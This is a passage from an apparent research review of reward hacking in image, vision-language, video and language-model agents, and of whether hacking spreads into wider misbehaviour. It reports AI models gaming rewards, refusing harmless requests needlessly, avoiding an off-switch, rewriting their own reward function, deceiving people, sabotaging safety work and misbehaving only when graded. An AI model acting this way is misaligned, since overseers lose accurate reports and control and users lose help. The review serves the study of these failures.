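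Rewards for legible writing cause a similar problem. The survey describes generators that cover pictures with gigantic text because a text-rendering reward measures only the words.

These rewards can be accurate in what they measure and still omit most of what the user wants. Hong and colleagues' contrast is still partly right, because the final answer may be most of what matters in a mathematics problem, whereas a list of objects is a small part of a picture. The checkable part of the task did improve after training with the detector as a reward, as the score GPT-4o gave the 1B model's images for agreement with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.291.

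### What people thought of the pictures

Most of these results rely on one model to rate pictures that another model's score helped to produce, and the two models can share a bias. Wang and colleagues held three quality scorers out of training, and all three rated the HPS-trained generator above the original, even though its pictures tended to be over-saturated. Only the measures of whether the pictures followed the prompt fell.

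In the *Pref-GRPO* study, five people checked 400 of the details that Gemini had judged. Gemini agreed with the majority 83% of the time. This supports using Gemini to check requested details, such as an object's colour, but the researchers didn't ask it whether the pictures were over-saturated or looked realistic.

Ba and colleagues collected human preferences for finished pictures. Ten annotators compared pairs of pictures for 300 prompts, considering both visual appeal and agreement with the prompt. They preferred the paper's method, which combines several rewards and uses separate targets for each prompt, over these alternatives:

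| Alternative | Comparisons won by the paper's method |
|---|---:|
| Original generator | 76% |
| Trained on HP, a preference scorer | 61% |
| Trained on HPS | 74% |
| Trained on a weighted sum of four rewards | 80% |

The method beat the weighted sum by slightly more than it beat the original generator, so training on four rewards added together may have done little to make people like the pictures more. However, the annotators didn't compare the weighted sum directly with the original generator. They didn't compare the HPS-trained pictures with the originals either, so the results don't establish which of those people preferred. The researchers also used the best checkpoint from each run, which leaves out the later stages of training, when hacking would be worst.

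Asking a model specifically about hacking may work better than asking for a general quality score. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of how pictures look in the early stages of collapse under each reward. Its judgments of whether hacking had occurred matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. They ran this check at intervals during training, and when it found early signs of collapse, they removed the reward responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

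## Experiments on models that interpret images

Models that interpret images are easier to evaluate than image generators because someone has usually recorded the right answer. Annotators have drawn boxes around the objects in a photograph or noted the value of each bar in a chart, so a checker can score the output without a learned reward model. This domain should therefore be the most likely to avoid reward hacking.

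### Training on the evaluation metric

Developers usually train an object detector to imitate the boxes annotators drew, then evaluate it with a metric that training did not use. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) added a second stage that trains on the metric. The model produces two outputs for each picture, and training makes the first output more likely if it scores higher than the second and less likely if it scores lower.

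The usual metric for detection is *mean average precision* (mAP). A detector gives each box a confidence score. To calculate average precision, we rank the boxes from most to least confident, go down the list, and measure the share of boxes so far that are correct each time the detector finds another object. mAP is the mean of average precision across object categories, such as cats and chairs. *Recall* is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds.

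| Task | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drawing boxes around objects | mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | Recall | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Labelling every pixel with its object | Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Writing captions | CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 120.0 | 134.5 |

These are large gains, but the reward and the test were nearly the same, so the experiment had no independent measure that could reveal reward hacking. The problem can be seen only by comparing the metric with what users need. A driver-assistance system, for example, most needs to find nearby pedestrians, while mAP weights every category equally and does not account for distance. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics might differ a lot from real use, and that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward.

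They did test one possible gap between reward and metric. Neither mAP nor panoptic quality is a sum of scores for single images, so they had to write per-image rewards that approximate each metric. The approximations and the full metrics rose together throughout training. The detector, trained without a KL penalty, reached an mAP of 52.3 after 20,000 steps, and its mAP was still rising slowly at 60,000.

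In a fourth task, the model added colour to black-and-white photographs. The reward was the share of vividly coloured pixels multiplied by a measure of how varied the hues were, and training raised the vivid share from 46% to 97%. The reward did not measure whether the colours were right, so a photograph of a forest would score higher with every hue equally common than in shades of green. Pinto and colleagues count the more colourful pictures as a success because a user may want a vivid image, but Hong and colleagues treated over-saturated colour in generated pictures as reward hacking.

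### Boxes that are too large or too small

Most box metrics depend on *intersection over union* (IoU), which compares a predicted box with the annotator's:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Evaluations often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose the correct box around a dog covers 60% of a photograph and the policy draws a box around the whole photograph. The two boxes overlap on 60% of the photograph and together cover all of it, so the IoU is 0.6 and the policy's box passes, although the policy has not located the dog. This works only for large objects. If the correct box covered 10% of the photograph, the same answer would score 0.1.

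If the reward is the IoU itself, without a threshold, tightening a loose box increases the reward. But a box that is slightly too large still scores higher than one that is too small by the same amount. For a target 10 units wide and 10 high, a centred 12 by 12 box scores 100/144, or 0.69, while an 8 by 8 box scores 64/100, or 0.64. When the position of the edges is uncertain, a policy therefore does better by drawing a larger box.

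Software agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have to find the button that matches a description and click on it. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on this task using two common rewards. The *hit reward* is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the target and 0 otherwise. The other reward is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the target, which is the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover.

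Rewarding hits made the boxes smaller, and their centres landed on the target more often, but the IoU fell later in training. The boxes grew larger when IoU was the reward, which raised the IoU but made the centres miss more often. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If a button runs from 0 to 10, a box from 0 to 22 has an IoU of 0.45, but its centre is at 11, so the click misses. A box from 4.5 to 5.5 has an IoU of only 0.1, but it has the same centre as the button, so the click hits.

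Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking. The small boxes seem harmless for an agent that only clicks, since nothing depends on their edges, but they would be a problem for someone who wanted to crop the button out of a screenshot. The large boxes are a clearer failure because they make the agent click in the wrong place.

Adding the two rewards together didn't reliably solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate. The repair in *GUI-G1* is a third reward for putting each edge in the right place. Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the distances of the four edges from their correct positions, as fractions of the screen's width or height. The extra reward is

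$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{1-e_1}+\frac{1}{1-e_2}+\frac{1}{1-e_3}+\frac{1}{1-e_4}}$$

Adding this term further improved both accuracy and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the right size. When the term was used alone, the model failed even to write its answers in the required format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is because poor predictions still earn a reward. For example, if a button takes up 3% of the screen's width and the predicted box is shifted sideways and downwards by 5%, the box misses the button completely but the formula still gives it 0.95. The final reward therefore gives this term a weight of only 0.125, compared with 1 for a hit and 0.25 for IoU.

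The finished model found the right item 90.3% of the time on the public ScreenSpot test. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the box repair, because Zhou and colleagues also removed the model's written reasoning and changed how GRPO weighted the examples.

### Listing objects that aren't there

IoU worked well as a reward in another experiment. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language model to draw one box around the thing a phrase describes. On a harder test that requires background knowledge, such as how to recognise a goalkeeper, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%. When they trained the same model to imitate annotated answers instead, accuracy fell to 54.8%.

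They then gave the model a harder task, in which it had to find every object on a list, including some that weren't in the picture. They used average precision as the reward, and the model ended up worse than it started:

| Reward | mAP on COCO | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Score on OVDEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
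| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with a deduction for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

COCO is a standard collection of annotated photographs, and OVDEval tests object detection from more varied descriptions. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct.

Training on mAP lowered mAP because the standard COCO software leaves out any category with no annotated object. Over a whole test set, every category appears somewhere, so false boxes count against the detector. During training, the software scores one picture at a time. If the model is asked to find dogs, umbrellas and buses and the picture contains only a dog, the software does not penalize boxes for umbrellas and buses. The model learned to predict every category it was asked to find and often repeated the same box.

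A lower test score alone doesn't prove reward hacking. Training on a different set of pictures, with simple one-word labels, also left the model below its starting point, with an mAP of 12.6. The model's outputs are better evidence of hacking. When average precision was the reward, they grew far longer during training, especially without a KL penalty, and the redundant boxes still received a fairly high reward.

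Shen and colleagues repaired the reward by multiplying mAP by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of annotated objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

If the picture contains three of the requested objects and the model draws 12 boxes, it keeps a quarter of the reward. With this rule, the outputs stayed short, and every measure in the table rose above its starting value. Before drawing any boxes, the model also began to work out which objects were present.

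A drawback of deducting reward for extra boxes is that adding a box that might be wrong puts the rest of the reward at risk. When Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the deduction, precision rose by 16.8 points but recall rose by only 1.1. The deduction also relies on complete annotations, since a correct box around an object that the annotators missed counts as an extra.

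The detection rewards in the earlier experiment by Pinto and colleagues already included something similar. Their recall reward deducted 0.3 for each duplicate box, and their reward for labelling pixels deducted 0.3 for each predicted object that matched nothing. This may partly explain why their rewards and metrics rose together, although they also used different models and a different training method. Both groups named mAP as the target, so judging whether a metric is safe to train on requires knowing how the software computes it for a single picture, not just its name.

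### Rewards for answering questions about pictures

Many tasks need an answer in words, which is harder to check than a box. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task in which a model receives a picture and a request, and has to help with harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each had first learned to imitate good answers. The reward came in three main versions:

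- The *outcome-only* reward depends on whether the model refused and whether the request was risky.
- The *answer-aware* reward adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- The *evidence-aware* reward also gives points for naming things in the picture, and deducts points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the picture's contents.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. It looked at the picture, the request, its risk label and the reference answer, and decided whether the response was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. The table gives the percentage of responses that it classed as hacks on requests with a clear risk label:

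| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, checked by keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Yao and colleagues designed the outcome-only reward to favour refusal. Refusing a risky request scores 3 points and answering it scores −3, while answering a harmless request scores 1.5 and refusing it scores −1.5. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a request being risky, the expected reward for refusing exceeds that for answering by $6p - 3(1-p)$. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third.

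The same reward is also flawed because it does not depend on what an answer says. It deducts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for any answer longer than five words. An irrelevant six-word reply to a harmless request receives 1.54, while a correct 40-word answer receives 1.20. The answer-aware reward lowers the reward for both needless refusals and empty replies, since neither shares many words with a helpful reference answer.

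Including ambiguous requests raised the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. Part of the increase comes from a mismatch between the reward and the reference response. The reward gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, but the reference response is an answer with a short safety note. A model that learns the reward correctly will therefore refuse these requests, contrary to the judge's assessment.

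### What larger models change

Larger models hacked less here, whereas larger networks often hacked more in the simulated control tasks of Pan and colleagues. The two results are compatible. In the traffic task, only the larger networks learned to increase their reward by stopping a car on the slip road. Here, even the smallest model can refuse or give an empty reply, and larger models are better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Larger models probably also gave fewer bad responses before this training, which would partly explain why hacking declined with size.

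The hacking rate also understates how many responses got worse. The judge scored each response against the one the same model gave before reinforcement learning. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than before, three times the share classed as hacks. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% were worse, although the average score rose by 0.22 on a 10-point scale. The average gain was largest for the 4B model, at 0.48, and didn't grow steadily with model size.

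Yao and colleagues also calculate the hacking rate among responses whose reward rose during training. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall rate, and they conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The result suggests that training rewards bad responses. But the calculation doesn't include whether the model's earlier response to the same request was also a hack, so it can't separate new failures from old ones that now get a higher reward. The comparison of responses before and after training is better evidence of harm.

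All these figures depend on a judge from the Qwen family, which also includes the trained models and the model that wrote the reference answers. If Qwen models tend to make the same errors, the judge may miss them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the hacking rates may include the judge's biases, and they didn't check the rates against a large set of human ratings.

### Checking whether the model used the picture

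The evidence-aware reward led to slightly more hacking than the answer-aware reward at all four sizes, even though it encourages the model to mention what the picture contains. A policy can earn the evidence points by naming objects from the picture without using them to answer the question. The differences are small, at 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points (7 to 11 of the 320 test responses), but they are more convincing together than separately because they are all in the same direction.

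For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that judged whether the image supported the response. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the keyword and model-based checks were used on different tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the check. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also checked the evidence during training and graded the results. The policy may have learned to satisfy that particular judge, which would lower the measured hacking rate whether or not the answers improved.

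On the chart questions, when the reward depended only on the format of the response, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, and the judge's scores for the responses fell. Most of this gap is unsurprising, because a format reward contains no information about the right answer. With rewards that took the answer into account, accuracy improved more than four times as much per unit of reward. A correct answer can still hide a failure. In one example, the policy read the right value from a chart but invented the visual evidence for it.

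### Learning speed and robustness

Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms using an extreme reward. The reward was 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for almost anything else, whatever the request. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 45.5% with the 8B model.

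The paper recommends GRPO when developers don't trust the reward. But a model can do well on this reward only by refusing everything, so the algorithm that learns it fastest looks the least robust. In the 2B runs, RLOO raised the reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and an algorithm that learned nothing would have done better than either. The comparison shows that slow learning limits the damage from a very bad reward, but a developer could get much the same protection by stopping training early.

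### Video models and the order of events

A model can also give the right answer without using the evidence it was supposed to use. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this *perception bypass*. For example, a model might guess from the wording of a question that a person who picked up a cup then drank from it.

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, followed this behaviour through training. Xu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on questions about videos, with a reward based 90% on the right answer and 10% on the right format. Xu then tested the model on 640 separate multiple-choice questions about the order of events, asking each one once with the original video and once with the frames shuffled. If the model relies on the order of events, shuffling should often change its answer.

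Before training had much effect, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. Between roughly steps 16 and 24, this rose to about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Training on correct answers alone thus made the model less sensitive to frame order, quickly enough that a developer who tested only occasionally would miss the change.

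"Stop watching" is too strong a description, because a model that recognises the answer from a single frame would also keep its answer when the frames are shuffled. An experiment that Xu cites tests this more directly. It removed the images altogether, and the trained policies did as well or better. Ignoring frame order would still be a serious fault in a video model used to judge robots, since opening and closing a drawer can produce the same frames in reverse order.

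### Penalising answers that survive shuffling

Xu then tried to prevent the shortcut by deducting $\lambda$ points whenever an answer was correct and shuffling didn't change it. The table gives the results late in training. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
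| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

A stronger penalty made the model more sensitive to frame order but much less accurate. Xu's interpretation is that the shortcut had inflated the accuracy and the penalty removed that inflation. The last column gives this some support, because correct answers that depended on frame order rose from 4% to 17% of all questions.

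The reward formula suggests a less favourable explanation for some of the lost accuracy, which is that the policy may be learning to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered properly from a single frame. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 point, but with $\lambda = 1$ it earns nothing if shuffling leaves it unchanged. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, which is more than a correct answer that survives shuffling. With $\lambda = 2$, the gap grows to 1.1 points.

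The shuffling test is also not an independent measure when the penalty uses the same shuffling. A policy could satisfy both by detecting out-of-order frames and changing its answer, without understanding the events any better. Testing the penalised models with a different change, such as blank frames or a video of another event, would help show whether this happens. The evidence that the shortcut appears without a penalty is stronger, because the reward in those runs did not use the test.

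With $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the share of unchanged answers climbed to about 89% before falling to 67%, so the penalty reversed a shortcut that had already formed. Xu also tested whether timing matters by adding the same penalty for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalised run. Adding it before the sharp rise brought the share down to 60%. Adding it during the rise brought the share to 74–78%, and adding it well afterwards left the share at 78–88%.

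Xu concludes that developers should apply the penalty early. However, the run with the penalty from the beginning developed the shortcut anyway, while the run where the penalty began slightly later did not. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. The late penalty might also have worked with more time, since the run that reversed its shortcut had 150 steps and the late one had only 50.

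## Experiments on whether hacking carries from one setting to another

Most of the experiments so far tested a policy on the kind of task it was trained on. They don't show whether language models repeat the known failures of older agents on the same tasks, or whether a model that has learned to hack one task will hack others.

### Old test environments with a new kind of agent

In 2017, researchers published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks for reinforcement learning agents. Some of the tasks keep two scores: an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine of the tasks into text and tried them on four language models without further training. On five tasks the two scores can differ. The table gives averages over 100 episodes for two of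 the models:

| Task | Possible exploit | GPT-5-mini, observed / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed / hidden |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one arrow tile instead of completing laps | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Making every plant look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut that costs observed reward only while a supervisor is present | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
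| Safe Interruptibility | Avoiding or disabling an off-switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
| Sokoban | Pushing a box somewhere it can't come back from | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as reward hacking. But their prompts showed the grid and the available actions without stating the goal, because the tasks might have appeared in the models' training data. A model that isn't told the goal can miss it without exploiting anything. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut in every kind of episode, even those where it lowered their observed reward, which looks more like ignoring the penalty than gaming it.

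When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that the missing goal isn't the main problem, since the Thinking version scored 48.4 without being told the goal. Still, stating the goal closed a little over half of the gap between the two models. Before the Instruct model was told the goal, its observed reward was −19.9, so it was failing by both measures.

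A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on Safe Interruptibility because it misidentified the tile that shuts it down as an item to collect and moved onto it.

### What training adds

The results after training are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four sizes scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two measures. After training on Boat Race, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. For the two largest, observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The racing boat that circled a lagoon and the simulated bicycle that rode in circles failed in much the same way, though they were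 very different kinds of agent. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden.

Çağatan and Zhao's baseline scores show that training on the faulty reward improved hidden performance, although their introduction says that reinforcement learning fails to improve it and can make it worse. The 7-billion-parameter model started at −56 on the hidden score in Absent Supervisor, and two of its three runs ended at about 10. On Boat Race it went from −23 to about 0. These policies still fell well short of what the designers wanted, but this wouldn't count as hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the trained policy with where it started.

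The researchers then tried four standard remedies:

- an algorithm that assigns credit to single steps instead of whole episodes
- a prompt that tells the model to consider unexplored regions
- a longer record of the model's own recent moves
- a bonus for varied output

None of them removed the exploits. The exploration prompt only delayed the shortcut, and a large enough bonus for variety made the output incoherent.

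Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the model is competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and never tries the safe route. The results on Island Navigation, a task where the observed and hidden scores are the same, fit this explanation. Smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode early lost them fewer points than wandering, and they never found the goal.

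Insufficient exploration is a poor explanation for the hacking in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, and the trained models earned 22 by looping, so a model that discovered laps would have gained almost nothing by switching. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more whenever the penalty is off, so a perfect explorer would still take it. All four remedies help a policy optimise the reward it has, but that reward is itself flawed. The experiments lack an obvious comparison, a run with a corrected reward, such as points for each completed lap.

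### From one exploit to another

A model could leave a new loophole alone because it can't find the exploit or because it isn't inclined to use it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, distinguishes these two explanations. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program that passed the faulty one was correct. The researchers trained models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13.

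When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request.

These rates come from models trained by imitation, because reinforcement learning hardly worked. Smaller Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak test had missed. The problem descriptions also contained hints about each exploit, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

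In other experiments on language models, hacking also spread to similar tasks. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on number puzzles also hacked two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and, less often, the harder LeetCode. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to exploit loopholes in realistic regulations and tested it on two collections of invented rules. Models trained on those collections found about 52% of the loopholes, and the best checkpoint of the model trained on realistic regulations found over 15 percentage points more. Picking the best checkpoint inflates this figure. The test also counts loopholes found, so it measures skill at finding them more than a tendency to use them without being asked.

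There is less direct evidence that hacking spreads beyond programming. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarises *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations where an assistant games a scoring method. Many of the conversations had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious exploits.

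*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies the same question using *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers extracted patterns from hacks in programming tasks and used them to steer a model away from hacking on 309 of Taylor's non-programming examples. Hacking fell substantially, which suggests that the two kinds of hack have something in common inside the model. The method didn't transfer entirely, though, because the researchers used another 91 examples to readjust its settings.

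*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then went further and rewrote their own reward function, something the training had never included. This happened in under 1% of attempts, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it.

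### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that cheats on tests would be a much bigger problem if it also became dishonest or harmful outside them. The idea that this might happen comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the original 2025 finding, in which a model trained on insecure code suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines. However, that model learned from bad examples rather than by exploiting a reward.

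Anthropic tested reward hacking itself later that year. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack and then trained it in the company's real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also considered harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary bad actors. In some tests it deceived people and undermined safety work. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on programming tasks.

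The most useful part of the study varied how the training instructions described hacking. Misbehaviour in other settings fell sharply when the instructions presented hacking as allowed, and was much higher when they strictly forbade it. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking a rule teaches it to break rules in general, while rewarding it for a permitted hack teaches it only that hack. Anthropic calls the permissive wording an *inoculation prompt* and uses it in training Claude as a backstop for hacks that nobody detects. The wording limits how far misbehaviour spreads but doesn't close the loophole, so developers still have to fix the reward.

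Other groups couldn't examine Anthropic's model or its environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, Olmo and GPT-OSS. The models trained on programming-contest problems with three built-in hacks. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the hacks, such as invented news articles.

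Most models learned to hack, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models trained only on the documents, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had the highest overall misalignment score, at 12.8%. The published overall scores match a simple average of six tests. This model scored 65% on the test of whether a model will frame a colleague, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. In the version with hints in the prompt, the most misaligned models scored between 4.0% and 6.4%.

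Yudelson and Ivanov found still less. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning in a varied set of programming environments, with no documents or hints, so the models had to discover the hacks themselves. Both models came to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The models also hacked some environments left out of training. In one that tested whether a model would take more processors than it should, GPT-OSS did the long calculations before the timer started, an exploit the researchers hadn't expected.

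Hacking spread only to a limited extent, even among hackable tasks. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried only the first exploit they came up with. They were sometimes wrong about what would earn reward. On the six tests of wider misbehaviour, scores stayed near zero, except for one fault that Kimi had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive for reward.

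Anthropic's second study, by Qi and colleagues in August 2026, also found a limit on how far hacking carries over. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find and called it "Hacker Opus". It cheated readily on benchmarks and other graded tasks. When nothing suggested it was being graded, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do harmful things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

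### Broad and bounded spread

| Study | What the models trained on | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Conversations that demonstrate hacks | In some models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Hints about hacks, then Anthropic's own programming tasks | Broad; confined to programming after training on human feedback |
| Golechha and colleagues | Descriptions of three hacks, then contest problems | Patchy, and highest in one test |
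| Yudelson and Ivanov | Varied programming tasks, with no description of the hacks | Almost none |
| Qi and colleagues | The worst environments Anthropic could find | Only when the task appeared to be graded |

These studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most. One candidate is the use of artificial documents describing hacks. Golechha and colleagues found that these documents raised misbehaviour in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic reported no such effect. Some of the misbehaviour that seems to spread from hacking may therefore come from the documents. They can't explain all of it, because models that were only given hints in the prompt also misbehaved a little.

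Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code, which makes the choice of model a weaker explanation. The variety of hacks may matter more. A model might learn hacking as a single trait if the same three hacks work on every problem, whereas many different hacks could teach it separate tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this explanation but acknowledge that it's hard to distinguish from not having trained long enough.

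They also tried a warning that forbade hacking, which had increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment. The warning made no difference on their tests of wider misbehaviour, but they introduced it partway through training, when the model already hacked. Reward dropped briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the warning in the transcripts they read. Using the warning from the first step would be a closer comparison with Anthropic's experiment.

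The KL penalty may also matter. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo models with a stronger penalty, the models were more likely to hack while their written reasoning described an honest solution, and they showed less misbehaviour beyond hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty and still found almost no such misbehaviour, so a penalty can't explain their result.

Differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. If a model misbehaves only when it expects grading, a study that uses ordinary conversation will find that misbehaviour spreads only narrowly, while a study whose tests resemble programming exercises may find that it spreads widely in the same model. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* gives this explanation some support. It reports that steering the open model Qwen3.6-27B towards treating its answer as automatically graded changed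 how often the model lied, hacked rewards and chose violent actions, although the researchers say they aren't sure how to interpret the result.

*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that outside graded tasks, models keep habits that were useful in training, such as a clickbait writing style, without pursuing reward. One commenter replied that evidence against this view is accumulating across models. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from looser rubric-based graders, which it can only flatter, and thinks models treat people as the looser kind. Hacker Opus is consistent with both the post's account and Schulman's, because both predict that a model will cheat openly in front of an automatic grader and show milder faults with a person.

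Results from imitation experiments call for extra caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. *School of Reward Hacks* and the EleutherAI experiment both rely on imitation, so similar checks would make their results more convincing.

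### Image models and robots

All of these experiments used text. The closest experiment with images is in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average rating rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after. On questions without pictures, the average after training was 41.2.

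The effects of narrow training can therefore spread in a vision-language model, to text as well as pictures. But Gulati and Raval trained the model on harmful answers, with no reward to exploit, so their result is closer to the insecure-code experiment than to reward hacking. The questions with and without pictures also covered different subjects, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the pictures.

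A brief search found no test of whether hacking carries from one task to another in image generators or in robot policies, including *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Luo and colleagues showed that a robot policy still opened the wrong drawer after they moved it from a simulator to a physical arm, but the task was the same in both.

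The drawer experiment could be extended to fill this gap. Researchers would train copies of one vision-language-action model on several drawer tasks, using a reward model that overrates the wrong drawer for half the copies and the simulator's completion signal for the rest. Without further training, both groups would then attempt new tasks, such as picking up one of two cups, and researchers would count wrong-object failures from the simulator's record. More failures in the group trained with the faulty reward would show that the fault had spread. Swapping the cups' positions would help to show whether the model generally ignores which object is named or tends to reach towards one side.

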